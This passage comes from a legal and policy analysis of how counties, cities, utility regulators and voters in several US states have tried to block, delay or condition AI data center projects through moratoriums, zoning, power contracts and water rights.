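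A dispute in DeKalb County, near Atlanta, is a closer case because Georgia gives more weight to what officials tell a developer. The film-studio company Shadowbox Studios sued the county for $30 million in August 2026. It claims that officials told it for three years that it could build a data center on its industrial land, and that it spent millions before the county imposed a moratorium. WSB-TV's *$30M lawsuit claims DeKalb leaders approved building data center, then issued moratorium* (2026) quotes an email in which the planning department interpreted data centers as similar to communications uses, which the county's 2015 zoning ordinance allowed by right. The ordinance did not list data centers themselves.

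In *Barker v. County of Forsyth* (1981), the Georgia Supreme Court recognized vested rights for owners who spend substantial sums in reliance on the existing zoning and the assurances of zoning officials. That decision helps Shadowbox, even without a building permit. The county's best argument is that the planners misread the ordinance and the elected commissioners never approved what the planners wrote. Officials generally cannot create a vested right by promising what the zoning forbids, so the case may depend on whether "communications" was a reasonable reading of the old ordinance. If Shadowbox wins on this point, the usual remedy is permission to build, so it would need another legal basis for the $30 million.

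In Chatham County, North Carolina, a developer spent $11 million on plans for a 750 MW project to serve cryptocurrency miners, and the county then adopted a one-year moratorium. A state judge exempted the developer in September, according to *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From One-Year Ban* (Beck, 2026). The outcomes of these disputes depend on more than spending, because each state has its own rule about which approvals and assurances count.

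### Due process and the missing property interest

DC BLOX, an Atlanta data center company, paid about $23 million for 23.5 acres beside the Nashville Zoo. On 21 July 2026, Nashville's Metro Council paused data center permits until 1 December and adopted strict permanent rules at the same meeting, according to Nashville Scene. The company sued in federal court three weeks later. Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the city's zoning administrator had earlier ruled that the site's zoning allowed a data center.

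The Fourteenth Amendment forbids state and local governments from depriving anyone of property without due process of law. Procedural due process normally entitles a person to notice and a hearing before officials take away a protected interest. Substantive due process forbids some arbitrary actions even when the procedure is fair. For either claim, a developer must first show a property interest. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the US Supreme Court held that a property interest requires a legitimate claim of entitlement, not just a hope.

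Judge Eli Richardson dismissed all nine of DC BLOX's claims in the autumn, mainly because he could not tell what property interest the company was asserting. Monterose (2026), in *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*, noted that the complaint was inconsistent on this point. DC BLOX owned its land, but the moratorium did not take it away. A permit can count as property, but generally only if it is ministerial.

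The company also claimed a vested right under Tennessee law, according to Techstrong IT. A 2014 state statute protects projects once a local government has approved a development plan or, where no plan is needed, a building permit. An administrator's ruling that the zoning allows the use is a weaker basis for such a right than either approval. WTVF's *Federal judge dismisses DC BLOX's lawsuit over proposed Nashville data center* reports that Richardson left five claims about Tennessee law to the state courts. He gave DC BLOX 21 days to rewrite three others.

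A developer with a clear property interest still faces difficulties with both kinds of due process claim. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court held that a rule affecting many people does not require an individual hearing for each of them. Developers in several federal lawsuits say that moratoriums expressly target them, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*. If a pause affects only one project, a judge may treat it more like a decision on that developer's permit, which normally requires a hearing.

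Under *Euclid*, a zoning rule violates substantive due process if it is clearly arbitrary and has no substantial relation to public health, safety, morals or welfare. A short pause to study noise, power and water will usually pass this test. Richardson acknowledged that DC BLOX might believe it had received a "raw deal", but held that unfairness alone does not create a federal claim.

A local government can also argue that the developer sued too early. Goldberg (2026), in *Mich. City Says Data Center Moratorium Suit Is Premature*, described a Michigan city's argument that its one-year pause was not a final decision a court could review. That defense is weaker when a pause has no clear end. In *SW Nashville EB Owner, LLC v. Metro. Gov't of Nashville*, Judge Hermandorfer wrote for a federal appeals court that Nashville had held up development of one parcel since mid-2022, although the owner's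 application followed all the zoning rules. The court held that the owner's takings and due process claims were ready for review (State Bar of Michigan, *e-Journal Summary*). The decision binds federal trial courts in Michigan and Tennessee, but a city with a one-year pause can still try to distinguish it because it concerned a hold of several years on one owner.

### Equal protection

DC BLOX also complained that Nashville had treated a competitor, RadiusDC, more favorably. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court held that even a single owner can sue under the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause, but the owner must show that officials intentionally treated it differently from others in a similar position without a rational basis.

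Richardson found that the two companies were not in a similar position. Nashville's moratorium covered zoning, grading and building permits but not trade permits, which are for work such as wiring and plumbing. A moratorium that sets its limits by stage of construction is easier to defend than one that names the companies that may proceed.

A developer can instead compare a data center with other industrial buildings. Rucci does this publicly, saying that the county's zoning would allow factories with greater effects. The argument could succeed if officials had no plausible reason to single out data centers. In *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled for a group home because the city required a special permit for it but not for similar buildings, and could not justify the difference. A county that faces a 330 MW request has an obvious reason to study data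 centers separately. The comparison would be stronger for a small server building with modest power needs.

### Which faults new wording can cure

Imperial County's mistake was partly in the drafting. Before voting again, supervisors could name the threat, explain how a permit would cause it and gather evidence. Legal 500 lists other faults that a local government can correct, such as adopting a pause by resolution when state law requires an ordinance, or defining data centers so broadly that the pause covers a local company's server room. A council worried about water can exempt data centers that use closed-loop cooling, and one with an indefinite pause can set an end date. According to Legal 500, courts often accept a pause of about a year.

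Rewording a moratorium cannot remove a project's vested right, so the county has to exempt the project or risk a judge doing so. Rewording also cannot give a county a power that state law withholds, which is the fault RCM Hill alleged in Texas. In Logan County, Illinois, the county board adopted a 12-month moratorium in May 2026, and the state's attorney, the elected lawyer who advises the county, declared it invalid. Olsen (2026), in *Data center moratorium declared invalid*, reported that this put a $5 billion project by the company Hut 8 back on track for a possible vote as soon as August. The board could vote again if its mistake was only procedural, but if it had no power to impose a moratorium, it would need the state legislature to grant that power.

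A faulty pause can also remain in force while the developer challenges it in court. To suspend it early, the developer usually needs a preliminary injunction and must show irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not repair. Companies linked to the developer Trent Overhue sued over two moratoriums in Missouri. They won an injunction against Benton County in October 2026, but the following month a judge refused one against the city of Springfield for lack of irreparable harm, according to KSMU's *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case* (2026). Springfield expected to extend its pause through February.

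A city that changes its permanent zoning does not need to show an emergency. Moreno Valley, a California city east of Los Angeles, adopted a 45-day moratorium on 17 November while it considered a permanent ban. The council member who proposed it called the city's approach "preemptive", according to KVCR News' *Moreno Valley, Riverside take steps to restrict data center development* (2026). Acting preemptively is a sensible reason to change the zoning, but it is hard to square with a pause that requires a current threat. Neighboring Riverside instead reaffirmed its existing zoning, which does not list data centers as an approved use even in industrial areas. Legal 500 warns that courts would almost certainly reject a complete ban as exclusionary zoning. That risk exists in states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan, which limit a locality's power to exclude a lawful land use entirely, but California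 cities have more freedom to leave a commercial use out of their zoning.

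## Saline Township, Michigan: a refusal undone by a settlement

In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, a farming community of 2,277 people near Ann Arbor, Michigan, refused to rezone land for one of the largest AI campuses in the country. Within five weeks the board agreed to a court judgment that let the project go ahead. The developer, Related Digital, is building the campus for Oracle and OpenAI as part of Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centers. The campus has contracts for 1,383 MW of power, which Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026) puts at about a quarter of the current peak capacity of DTE, the local electric utility.

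OpenAI describes Stargate as infrastructure for its most advanced AI, but the campus may also run models for users. At the groundbreaking, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman spoke of medical research, private tutoring and small businesses, according to WVPE's *Company leaders optimistic “responsible development” of Saline data center will set example* (2026).

### Five weeks from refusal to judgment

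Related Digital asked the township to rezone 575 acres from agricultural to industrial use, with the data center on 250 of them. On 10 September the board voted 4–1 against. Treasurer Jennifer Zink said the project conflicted with the township's master plan and that the fire department and emergency services were not prepared for it, according to Planet Detroit (2025). Two days later the landowners and a company affiliated with Related Digital sued in Washtenaw County Circuit Court. They claimed the refusal was exclusionary zoning, meaning the township had unreasonably kept out a legitimate land use.

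On 1 October the board and the planning commission met their lawyers in closed session for more than two hours. The board then voted 4–1 to pursue a settlement. The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response* reports that only Supervisor Jim Marion was opposed. The consent judgment was filed in court on 15 October. A consent judgment is a settlement that the parties negotiate and a judge signs, which makes it enforceable as a court order and binding on later township boards.

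The judgment rules out evaporative cooling. Township attorney Fred Lucas told The Sun Times News that, with the closed-loop design, the campus will use water only for bathrooms, hand washing and landscaping. The campus will have its own well, and the developer must install monitoring wells and replace any neighbor's well that fails. Resident Tim Bruneau objected that closed-loop cooling needs more electricity, and a University of Michigan report supports that claim.

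Noise may not exceed 55 decibels, somewhat quieter than ordinary conversation. About 200 acres of the site must remain farmland, wetland or open space, including 47.5 acres of wetland under a conservation easement, which permanently restricts development. In April 2026 the developer and its financial partner Blackstone said they would preserve 750 acres, which must include land elsewhere because the whole site is smaller than that.

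Related Digital also agreed not to expand the campus and to set up a fund for dismantling it. It committed $8 million to area fire services, $4 million to farmland preservation and $2 million to community projects. Together these payments equal about 0.2 percent of the $7 billion the project was then expected to cost. Bruneau thought the township should have demanded much more or refused to settle.

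### Michigan's rule against exclusionary zoning

The Michigan Zoning Enabling Act gives townships the power to zone. Section 207 bars them from totally prohibiting a land use for which there is a demonstrated need in the township or the surrounding area, unless the use is unlawful or the township has no appropriate location for it. The Michigan Supreme Court had already held, in *Kropf v. City of Sterling Heights* (1974), that an ordinance excluding a legitimate use from an entire municipality carries a "strong taint" of unlawful discrimination.

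Saline Township was vulnerable because it had no industrial areas, as Lucas acknowledged. Even a small industrial district would have let the township argue that Related Digital had picked the wrong parcel, but without one, its refusal looked more like a ban on data centers.

Related Digital would still have had to prove need. It could have cited the demand for computing and the two companies waiting to use the campus. The township could have replied that national demand for AI does not create a need in Washtenaw County, since neither training nor most uses of a finished model require a site nearby. It could also have named other places in the region that were willing to host data centers. Zink's concerns about emergency services might have supported an argument that the township had no appropriate location, although money for the fire department could partly solve that problem. The parties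 settled before the court had to decide these questions.

In *Schwartz v. City of Flint* (1986), the Michigan Supreme Court held that courts cannot rezone land but can forbid a city to interfere with a specific use that they find reasonable. If the township had lost the lawsuit, such an order could have allowed the campus to proceed without the farmland fund or the promise not to expand.

Lucas told residents that winning the lawsuit would not prevent later data center proposals on the same land, according to Planet Detroit (2025). The township might therefore have paid for a full defense and then faced another application.

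### Why the board settled

The lawyers warned that the plaintiffs could amend their complaint to seek substantial damages. According to Bruneau, they frightened the board by citing a $50 million judgment against a community in northern Michigan. An award of that size would come to about $22,000 per resident of Saline Township, nearly eight times the amount per person that RCM Hill threatened to seek from Hill County. Lucas said such an outcome is "rare, but it's not impossible."

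The comparison probably overstated the danger. The judgment appears to be the award of about $49 million to wineries that sued Peninsula Township, made in 2025 in a dispute over what existing wineries could do on their land. Saline Township had refused to allow a new use on land that kept its value as farmland, which makes a large award harder to justify. But the township would have needed experts on land use, noise and the demand for data centers even to defend the refusal. Insurance might not have removed the risk, because liability policies for local governments often exclude or limit coverage of land-use claims.

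Lucas also told The Sun Times News he worried that if Oracle withdrew, the developer could seek a partnership with a public institution. Michigan's public universities are largely exempt from local zoning and property tax, so the township could have ended up with a data center it could neither control nor tax. Related Digital estimated that the township would receive at least $1.6 million a year from the campus through 2039. Lucas called the settlement "the lesser of two evils" and thought other Michigan communities might be better able to resist.

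The settlement also prevented residents from forcing a vote on the rezoning. Michigan law lets township voters petition for a referendum on a rezoning, but Lucas said they could not use one to challenge a consent judgment, according to The Sun Times News. If the board had approved the rezoning in September, opponents could have tried to overturn it by referendum. But even a successful referendum would have left the township open to the same exclusionary-zoning claim.

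Kathryn Haushalter, a nearby landowner, tried to reopen the case. She argued that the judgment was a form of conditional rezoning that the township's ordinance prohibited, and that the board had violated the Open Meetings Act by not approving the settlement in public. The township said the minutes she relied on contained an error. A judge refused to let her join the lawsuit, Planet Detroit reports. She asked the court to reconsider, and she and other residents filed a separate complaint. Setting aside the judgment would not by itself have defeated the project, because the developer could have resumed its original suit.

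In January 2026 the board changed its zoning map to match the judgment. It later voted 5–0 to mark the site as agricultural again, according to The Sun Times News. Attorney David Landry, who had negotiated the settlement, said this would not stop the campus. The developer's right to build came from the judgment, so the board could not revoke it by changing the map.

### The commission's review of the power contracts

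The campus also needed electricity. On 3 November 2025, DTE's electric company asked the Michigan Public Service Commission to approve two contracts with Green Chile Ventures, an Oracle subsidiary. One was for power, and the other was for 1,383 MW of batteries that DTE would own and Green Chile Ventures would pay for over 15 years. Both were special contracts, which a utility negotiates with a single customer instead of using a published large-load tariff.

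DTE requested *ex parte* approval, under which the commission's staff would review the contracts without a contested hearing. In a contested hearing, the attorney general and consumer groups can seek confidential documents, present witnesses and cross-examine the utility's experts. Michigan law allows approval without one if the approval will not increase other customers' rates or the cost of serving them. The commission therefore had to decide whether the contracts met that condition before those customers' representatives could test DTE's figures.

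DTE said the project could be canceled if the commission did not grant approval by 5 December. The commission let that date pass, according to WHMI's *Michigan Regulators Blow Past DTE Energy’s Data Center Deadline* (2025), and the project continued. By then the commission had received more than 5,000 online comments, and over 800 people had attended a virtual hearing.

On 18 December all three commissioners approved the contracts with conditions. Under the terms set out in the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025), Green Chile Ventures must pay for at least 80 percent of its contracted demand, or about 1,106 MW, even if the computers are idle. Commissioner Shaquila Myers put the minimum fees for leaving early at $2.3 billion under the supply contract and $3.9 billion under the battery contract.

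The commission required DTE to absorb any cost that it could not recover from Green Chile Ventures. In a power shortage, DTE must also reduce or cut off power to the data center before it disconnects other customers. That condition would interrupt the campus only in a rare emergency. Michigan has had no involuntary cutoff caused by a lack of generation since its regional power market began.

The public had a harder time judging the promised savings. The commission's announcement cited DTE's estimate of about $300 million in net benefits to other customers. At the meeting, Commissioner Katherine Peretick put the benefits at up to $300 million a year, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *Minutes of the Regular Commission Meeting* (2025). Over 19 years, the two estimates could differ by billions of dollars. The commissioners and staff had read the full contracts, but the public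 versions were heavily redacted.

### The attorney general's challenge

Attorney General Dana Nessel petitioned for a rehearing in January 2026. She argued that the commission had no authority to approve the contracts without a contested case, and that many of its conditions required only assurances from DTE. She objected again after DTE filed its letter accepting the conditions.

The commission had ordered DTE to state that Green Chile Ventures' payments would cover the cost of serving the company, so that other customers would not pay. DTE's letter instead said that Green Chile's "aggregate revenues" would cover those costs. Nessel argued that this wording could let DTE charge other customers more in the early years, as long as the total balanced by the end of the 19-year contract. In the letter, DTE also reserved the right to contest future commission decisions. Mathews (2026) quotes the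 letter in *AG Files Motion To Reopen "Conditional Approval" Of DTE Data Center Contracts*.

On 27 March the commission denied the rehearing and Nessel's motion to reopen the case. It found that the reference to aggregate revenues did not change the protections it had ordered, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General's Efforts to Review DTE Data Center Contracts Rejected Again* (2026). The same day it approved the first 332 MW of batteries. The Michigan Public Service Commission's *In the matter of the application of DTE Electric Company* (2026) kept the December conditions in force but left the method of recovering battery costs to later rate cases.

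Nessel's concern was reasonable, because other customers' protection depends on how the commission divides costs in those cases. But the commission can hold DTE to the condition that those customers must not pay, whatever DTE wrote in its letter. Myers also noted that the commission could order DTE to justify itself if costs fell on other customers.

Nessel then appealed to the courts, where she faced an unfavorable precedent. In a 1997 case, the Michigan Court of Appeals upheld *ex parte* approval of another special contract. Then-Attorney General Frank Kelley had argued that such approval was lawful only if the contract could never raise other customers' costs. Commission Chair Dan Scripps said the court had rejected that requirement and asked only whether the approval by itself raised costs. Nessel's appeal was still pending in late April. According to CBS News' *Michigan AG Nessel appeals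 approval of DTE's Saline data center contracts*, she wanted the court to undo the approval and allow a contested hearing. The commission could still approve the contracts after that hearing.

### Whether either body could have stopped the campus

The developer kept building during the appeal. Saline Township warned drivers to expect concrete trucks for the foundations from 9 February. In April the companies announced financing for what had become a $16 billion project and said major construction was well under way. A ceremonial groundbreaking took place on 1 June, and the companies then expected the first part to open in early 2027.

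By July the estimated cost exceeded $43 billion, according to *Saline Township to vote on 12-year tax break* (Braddock, 2026). *Saline Township board approves Oracle tax abatement* (Lee, 2026) reported that the township board then approved a tax abatement for Oracle but capped it at the project's original $4.8 billion cost. The board could no longer block construction, but it still had some control over public money.

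The township's best chance to stop the campus had been the rezoning vote. It had the legal authority to refuse, but it would then have had to win in court. Money for lawyers and experts might have let it test whether a national demand for AI computing counts as a local need. Setting aside some industrial land beforehand would have helped more, because the township could then have opposed this site without appearing to exclude all data centers.

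The legislature could also change section 207 to let a locality refuse data centers above a certain power demand, or justify a refusal by pointing to suitable sites elsewhere in the region. But even if Saline Township had had stronger legal grounds to refuse, the project might only have moved to another site. Related Digital owned 476 acres in neighboring Bridgewater Township, though it later promised not to develop them.

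The Public Service Commission had more expertise and money than the township, but less authority to refuse the campus. It does not regulate where developers put data centers or how much water they use, and Michigan utilities must serve customers in their territory. Peretick said the commission also could not consider "the merits of AI generally." It could have rejected the special contracts, but Scripps noted that Green Chile Ventures could then have taken service under DTE's D11 rate. That rate required only a five-year commitment and a lower minimum bill. Rejecting the contracts might have delayed the campus while leaving other customers with less protection.

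Michigan's later review of a Google data center is the closest guide to what a contested hearing might have changed. Michigan Public's *Michigan regulators OK DTE contracts for Google data center* (2026) reports that the commission held a contested hearing before unanimously approving contracts for the 1 GW project in Van Buren Township on 1 October 2026. Nessel took part and asked for a 90 percent minimum bill, but the commission kept it at 80 percent.

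| | DTE's ordinary D11 rate | Oracle, without a contested hearing | Google, after a contested hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum commitment | 5 years | 19 years | 20 years |
| Minimum share of contracted demand | 50–60% | 80% | 80% |
| Payment for leaving early | None stated | Up to 10 years of minimum bills | Enough to ensure at least 15 years of minimum bills |

A hearing would probably have delayed the Saline campus and perhaps led to a larger exit payment, but Google's case suggests that the commission would still have granted approval. To stop a campus through the commission, Michigan would need a law that limits a utility's duty to serve very large customers, or lets the commission refuse them for reasons beyond cost and reliability.

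Since the Saline dispute, local governments have tried to act earlier. At least 19 in Michigan have adopted moratoriums, according to Thubron's *Michigan residents voted down a $16 billion Stargate AI data center*. A bipartisan bill would impose a one-year statewide pause, but House Speaker Matt Hall and Governor Gretchen Whitmer, who spoke at the Saline groundbreaking, oppose it.

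## Tucson, Arizona: a refusal of water and a change of cooling

In August 2025 the mayor and council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a planned data center called Project Blue, so the project could not get the city water it needed for cooling. Unlike Saline Township's refusal, this one stood. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, then chose a cooling system that uses very little water and began building on the same land, outside the city limits.

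### The annexation plan

The 290-acre site lies near the Pima County Fairgrounds. In June 2025 the county rezoned it for uses that include data centers and agreed to sell it to Beale, provided Tucson annexed it. *Project Blue*, the city's information page for residents, set out the terms that Beale and city staff had drafted.

The campus would have cooled its first phase with drinking water for less than two years and then switched to reclaimed water, which is mostly treated wastewater. At full size, this site and a second one inside the city would have used an average of 1,910 acre-feet of reclaimed water a year, about 6 percent of the city's supply. An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons.

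Beale would have paid for more than $100 million of new reclaimed-water infrastructure. It would also have had to replace every gallon it used, either by funding water savings or by paying the city an estimated $750 per acre-foot. At full size, that charge would have been about $1.4 million a year, while the first phase alone would have cost $3.6 billion, so the price of water would hardly have affected Beale's plans. The city's main control over the project was its power to cap deliveries and shut off the supply.

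The council ended the talks on 6 August. In the City of Tucson's *Motions Adopted Under Aug. 6, 2025, Study Session Item 8/Project Blue* (2025), members resolved not to "consider or approve Project Blue as it has been proposed" and canceled the annexation hearing. They had reasons besides water. Early nondisclosure agreements had kept much of the plan secret, and council member Nikki Lee, who represents the area, said the project "got off on the wrong foot", according to AZ Luminaria's *Tucson city council rejects Project Blue amid intense community pressure* (2025).

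Later that month the council adopted an ordinance regulating large water users, as KJZZ's *After ousting Project Blue, Tucson adopts new city regulations* (2025) reports. It had also started work on zoning rules that would require its approval for each large data center. Neither measure applies outside the city. Before the vote, the City of Tucson had warned residents in a bulletin that without annexation the project would go ahead just outside the city, where the city would have "no formal role".

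### The redesign and the power contract

When Beale and Pima County renewed their agreement in December 2025, Beale promised a closed-loop, air-cooled system and agreed to secure water rights through the Arizona Department of Water Resources. In January the department approved permits for up to 96.5 acre-feet a year from wells on the site. According to the Arizona Daily Star's *Beale drilling two wells at Project Blue data center site*, the company expects to use 15,000 to 20,000 gallons a day, or 17 to 22 acre-feet a year. That is about 1 percent of what the original plan allowed for the two sites.

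Filling the cooling loop would take another one to three million gallons. Even if Beale replaced three million gallons every five years, the shortest interval that manufacturers recommend, this would add less than two acre-feet a year. The city's refusal therefore greatly reduced the project's demand for water, although the water it still needs will be groundwater instead of treated wastewater.

In December, the Arizona Corporation Commission, which regulates the state's private electric utilities, approved a contract for Tucson Electric Power to supply the campus with up to 286 MW. Attorney General Kris Mayes, the City of Tucson and local organizers petitioned for a rehearing, according to ABC15's *Two Southern Arizona data centers move forward*. The city had given up its chance to negotiate terms with Beale, so it had to take its objections to the state commission.

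The county completed the land sale on Christmas Eve, and by April 2026 contractors were clearing and grading the site. KGUN 9's *Land prep begins for Project Blue construction* reports that Beale expected the site to open in 2028. A judge had just rejected opponents' claim that the county had tried to hide the purpose of the rezoning, and the opponents planned to appeal.

Water for dust control then caused more trouble than water for cooling. Tucson found that a contractor had obtained a city construction meter and was trucking water to the site, so it revoked the meter. In May the county cited the contractor for dust violations and threatened fines of up to $10,000 a day. Beale paused site work while the contractor looked for another source. In July a Tucson recycling and green waste business stopped selling water to the construction crews after a public backlash (Cree, 2026, *Tucson business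 halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*). A private seller can refuse for almost any reason, but a contractor can usually find another seller or truck water from farther away.

Little evidence suggests that Beale designed Project Blue for frontier training. According to the city's page, the developer picked Tucson because it lies near Phoenix, Los Angeles and Las Vegas. The page also named cloud computing as the main use of data centers. Cloud computing benefits from being close to customers, but training does not. AZ Luminaria linked the project to Amazon in August 2025, but Beale did not name a tenant in its statement to KGUN 9 the following April. A tenant could still fill the buildings with AI chips.

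Elon Musk's proposed $50 billion AI campus near Willcox, in Arizona's rural southeast, may soon provide a clearer test. Migoya (2026), in *Elon Musk picks a big name for massive AI data center*, reported that the project faced questions about water and power ahead of a hearing on 9 December.

### Which water refusals are discretionary

Tucson could refuse because annexation is a political decision, and a landowner outside a city generally has no right to it. City-owned utilities usually have to serve customers within their service area on equal terms, but they have no duty to serve outsiders unless they have agreed to. Inside its own territory, a city is better protected if it sets the rules before a developer applies.

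In December 2024 Marana, a town northwest of Tucson, passed an ordinance that bars the town utility from supplying drinking water to cool data centers. In January 2026 the town council rezoned about 600 acres for two data centers by Beale, which plans to cool them with air. Each will need 550 to 750 MW, according to KGUN 9's *Data center moves forward*, so together they would be as large as the biggest AI campuses now running. The ordinance determined how Beale would cool the data centers but did not limit how many it could build.

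A developer that pumps its own water usually needs a state right or permit instead. Under Arizona's Groundwater Management Act of 1980, this requirement applies to large wells around Tucson. State officials check an application against criteria in the statute, and they cannot refuse it because a neighboring city dislikes the project. Beale could therefore get a groundwater permit five months after the council had turned down its project.

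Western states generally allocate water from rivers and streams by prior appropriation, under which the holders of the oldest rights get their water first in a shortage. Developers there often buy a farm's water right, but they need the state's approval to change it from irrigation to industrial use. Officials can refuse if the change would harm other users. Some statutes also let them consider the public welfare, which gives them more discretion.

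Discharge permits give agencies the least discretion. Under the Clean Water Act, the permitting agency limits the heat, salts and treatment chemicals that a plant may release into a river or stream, and it normally grants the permit to an applicant who can meet those limits. These permits matter little for an air-cooled campus, which has almost nothing to discharge.

Some states only require large users to report how much water they withdraw. A Virginia provision reproduced in Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting* lets a state board require most users to register withdrawals that average more than 10,000 gallons a day in any month. Registration gives officials a record of how much water a data center uses, but no power to turn one down.

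### How much water a gigawatt needs

Engineers measure a data center's water use in liters per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity its computers consume. If evaporative cooling takes 1.8 liters per kWh, computers drawing 1 GW, or 24 million kWh a day, need 43.2 million liters of water a day (about 11.4 million gallons). At that rate, a limit of 100,000 gallons a day (about 379,000 liters) would allow roughly 210,000 kWh a day, a constant load of about 9 MW.

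Published rates vary widely. The Kansas Department of Commerce's *DC Mythbuster* (2026), from a state agency that promotes data centers, gives about 530,000 gallons a day for a 100 MW site with evaporative cooling. Slides from Barber County, also in Kansas, give 1 to 3 million gallons for a site of that size, and 12,000 if it is air-cooled. Scaled up in proportion, their figures imply very different limits:

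| Cooling and source of the rate | Gallons a day for 1 GW | Load allowed by 100,000 gallons a day |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporative, assumed 1.8 liters per kWh | 11.4 million | 9 MW |
| Evaporative, Kansas Department of Commerce | 5.3 million | 19 MW |
| Evaporative, Barber County | 10–30 million | 3–10 MW |
| Air-cooled, Barber County | 120,000 | 833 MW |

A limit of 100,000 gallons a day would rule out a frontier training cluster that used water at any of the evaporative rates, but an air-cooled campus of several hundred megawatts could comply. Project Blue would comply even if it pumped the full 96.5 acre-feet a year its permits allow, which is about 86,000 gallons a day.

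The term "closed-loop" can mislead officials who write such limits, because a closed-loop system may still release its heat through a cooling tower, which evaporates water even when the loop is well sealed. The Kansas Department of Commerce says closed-loop systems can reduce freshwater use by up to 70 percent, far less than the reduction Beale promises with air cooling. An ordinance that limits gallons is safer than one that exempts closed-loop designs.

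Air cooling saves water but uses more electricity for fans and refrigeration. Barber County lists "higher energy use" as a drawback but gives no amount, and the increase depends heavily on the climate. If air cooling raised the power needed for cooling and other equipment from 20 percent to 30 percent of the computing load, a campus with 1 GW of computing would need another 100 MW. Both percentages are within the range that Epoch AI gives for large sites. The increase is greatest on hot afternoons, when other customers are also running their air conditioners. Strict water limits therefore make a developer more dependent on its utility or its own generators.

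### The ten-year ban in Emporia, Kansas

In November 2026 voters in Emporia, Kansas, adopted a ten-year ban on "high-impact" data centers, according to Holzman's *The Place Where a Candidate Promising to Do Less on Data Centers*. Voters favored new limits or requirements in 40 of the 41 local measures on ballots that day, including Emporia's, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. KVOE reports that city leaders had earlier welcomed plans for a gigawatt-scale campus in one of Emporia's industrial parks.

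The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that a ten-year Kansas ban on "high-impact" centers covers those that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. If that were the only test, a gigawatt campus could come close to complying by using air cooling. At Barber County's rate, it would exceed the limit by a fifth, and the developer could comply by building a slightly smaller campus.

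The Kansas petitions generally cover any facility whose peak demand exceeds 10 MW or whose water use exceeds 100,000 gallons a day, according to Techstrong IT. The City of Edgerton's *City Response to Citizen-Led Petition* quotes a local proposal with this wording. If Emporia's ordinance follows the same pattern, a developer could avoid the water limit by changing the cooling, but the site would still be covered because no frontier cluster can run on 10 MW. At 1.8 liters per kWh, an evaporatively cooled site reaches both limits at nearly the same size, so the water limit would add little to the power limit.

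Voters in Ottawa, another Kansas city, banned data centers above 25 MW for ten years. O'Shea Becker reported in *Citizen-led effort ends in landslide win for Ottawa hyperscale data center ban* that about 72 percent were in favor. Under Kansas law, a city's governing body cannot repeal or amend such an ordinance for ten years unless voters do so first.

Emporia's ban may not survive in court, because Kansas lets residents propose legislative ordinances by petition but not administrative ones. According to KSHB 41's *Can Kansas voters block data centers*, the distinction depends on whether an ordinance mainly pursues its own goals or decides how to carry out another policy. Emporia's commissioners asked a court in August whether the measure could proceed, and a judge ordered them to put it on the ballot while the legal review continued. After the vote, the city said it was still waiting for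 a ruling. A general ban on large data centers looks like legislation, since it sets a new policy for every future applicant. The city's argument would be stronger if the ordinance mainly directed how staff handle permits under the existing zoning code.

The Kansas Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 531* (2026), introduced in March, would bar new large-load data centers from any county that had a declared drought emergency in the previous three years. The ban would apply even to air-cooled campuses, so a developer would have to choose another county or wait.

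### The Stratos water right in Utah

The investor Kevin O'Leary's company wants to build a data center complex called Stratos, with its own gas-fired power plant, in Box Elder County, Utah. The county approved the project in May 2026, and the Military Installation Development Authority controls land use there. Much of the remaining dispute concerns water that would otherwise flow toward the shrinking Great Salt Lake.

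The developers said they were seeking rights to a total of 13,000 acre-feet of water a year, according to FOX 13's *More than 2,300 protest filings challenge water application*. One of those rights belongs to a ranch, dates from 1904 and covers 1,900 acre-feet. KUER's *More than 3,700 protests lodged over water rights* (2026) reports that by early May more than 3,700 people had filed protests against changing that right from farm to industrial use. The agency's spokesperson had never seen more than a handful of protests on one application.

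The ranch then withdrew its application. The protests would not carry over to a new one and nobody would get back the $15 filing fee, according to *Water rights paperwork tied to Box Elder data center withdrawn* (Lipkin, 2026), so opponents had to start again with each application. A separate entity had already applied for another water right for the project, according to Utah Public Radio's *There's another water rights application for the Box Elder County data center* (2026).

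O'Leary's company filed a new application for the ranch's water in October. It describes 11 clusters of data center buildings and 7.5 GW of gas generation, according to KSL's *Stratos Project water application reveals new details on massive data center*. At full size, the project would divert up to 1,712 acre-feet a year and consume about 987, and the rest would return to the ground or streams. The developer says the project would consume less water than the ranch does now, according to KSL's *Environmental groups file challenge to Stratos data center water-use application*.

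Consumption of 987 acre-feet a year is about 880,000 gallons a day. At 1.8 liters per kWh, that would cool only about 77 MW of computers by evaporation, and the power plant also needs water. Ben Abbott, an ecologist who leads the nonprofit Grow the Flow, said the water use per unit of power would be 10 to 100 times lower than at today's best plants. He thought this was impossible for combined-cycle plants, which use a gas turbine's waste heat to run a steam turbine.

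Abbott may have overstated that point, because some gas plants in the Nevada desert already use air to condense their steam. But his demand for an explanation is fair, because the application refers to combined-cycle plants in one place and reciprocating (piston) engines in another. These designs have different cooling needs, so the state can hardly judge the water estimate until it knows which one the company will build.

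More than 900 formal protests, signed by thousands of people, arrived by the 1 December deadline. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Protest period over Stratos Project water rights ends, so what happens next?* (2026), the objectors include the Bear River Canal Company, which holds older rights, and Utah's own Division of Wildlife Resources. The division argued that the application appeared to enlarge the ranch's right. Environmental groups also objected that a seasonal farm supply would become a year-round industrial one.

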